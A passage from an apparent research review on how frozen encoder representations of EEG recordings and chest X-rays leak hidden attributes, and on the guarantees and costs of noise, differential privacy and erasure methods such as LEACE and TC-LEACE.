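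On the main dataset, with 20 people, the correlation exceeded that of the controls by 0.40 for BIOT, 0.28 for LaBraM and 0.39 for EEGPT. The 95% intervals were all above zero, though they are based on five random splits with seven test people each. A head fitted to one encoder also worked on the other two once Tai added a linear map between their representations. An attacker who has labels for one encoder may therefore not need to train a separate attribute head for another.

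If the recipient already had examples from the same 20 people, comparing vectors identified the right person 95% of the time for BIOT and 47% for EEGPT. These results don't show that a recipient could identify a stranger or reconstruct the recording.

Adding random noise to the vectors made people harder to identify but left the spectrum readable. Tai explains this with a simplified model in which the attribute has strength α in the representation and the noise has variance σ². The correlation between the attribute and the best linear estimate is then

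1 / √(1 + σ²/α).

Noise with the same variance as the attribute still leaves a correlation of 0.71, and noise with nine times the variance leaves 0.32. Tai also trained the downstream head with differential privacy, which limits what the head can reveal about any one training example. This left the leakage essentially unchanged, as one would expect, because a recipient who holds the frozen encoder's vectors can ignore that head.

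Tai's controls do not account for what a permitted label would reveal, so the results measure marginal leakage. The spectrum may also be useful for permitted tasks, and it is unknown how much of the leakage an owner could remove without harming them.

### Guarantees against nonlinear heads

Some recent erasers, including Obliviator (2025), are designed to make the vector fully statistically independent of the attribute. If an owner achieved this, no head could learn the attribute from the vector alone. But He and colleagues prove that their conflict applies here too. When the label and attribute are associated, a vector that is independent of the attribute but still informative about the label must reveal more about the attribute to someone who knows the label.

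Independence can fail to protect the attribute even when the attribute has no association with the label. For example, a vector that records only whether the label and attribute agree gives no information about either on its own, but anyone who has the vector and learns the label can work out the attribute.

For a permitted task, the representation should be independent of the hidden attribute among inputs with the same label. This would stop every head from learning more about the attribute than the label reveals. TC-LEACE meets only the part of this condition that concerns averages, and the tests by He and colleagues included no nonlinear version. They also cite a proof by Stadler and colleagues (2024) that a representation cannot both be highly useful and limit the leakage of every other attribute to what the label reveals. An owner can therefore hope to protect an attribute chosen in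 advance, but not all attributes at once.

| Method or condition | Heads it provably stops | Measured cost to the permitted task |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial removal | None | From no loss to 45 points of accuracy |
| LEACE | Linear heads trained with a convex loss, on the fitting data | X-rays: 0.176 AUROC for a linear head, 0.021 for a neural network |
| TC-LEACE | The same heads, among inputs with the same label | X-rays: 0.042 and 0.015 |
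| Independence from the attribute | All heads that see only the vector | Not tested by He and colleagues |
| Independence given the label | All heads, beyond what the label reveals | Not tested by He and colleagues |

An owner with a single permitted task could release only a score for that task instead of a vector. In the X-ray test, this would still have leaked information about chest tubes. The linear head's score for a collapsed lung, computed from the original vectors, detected chest tubes with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.886 for the true diagnosis. The head had probably learned to treat a visible tube as a sign of a collapsed lung.
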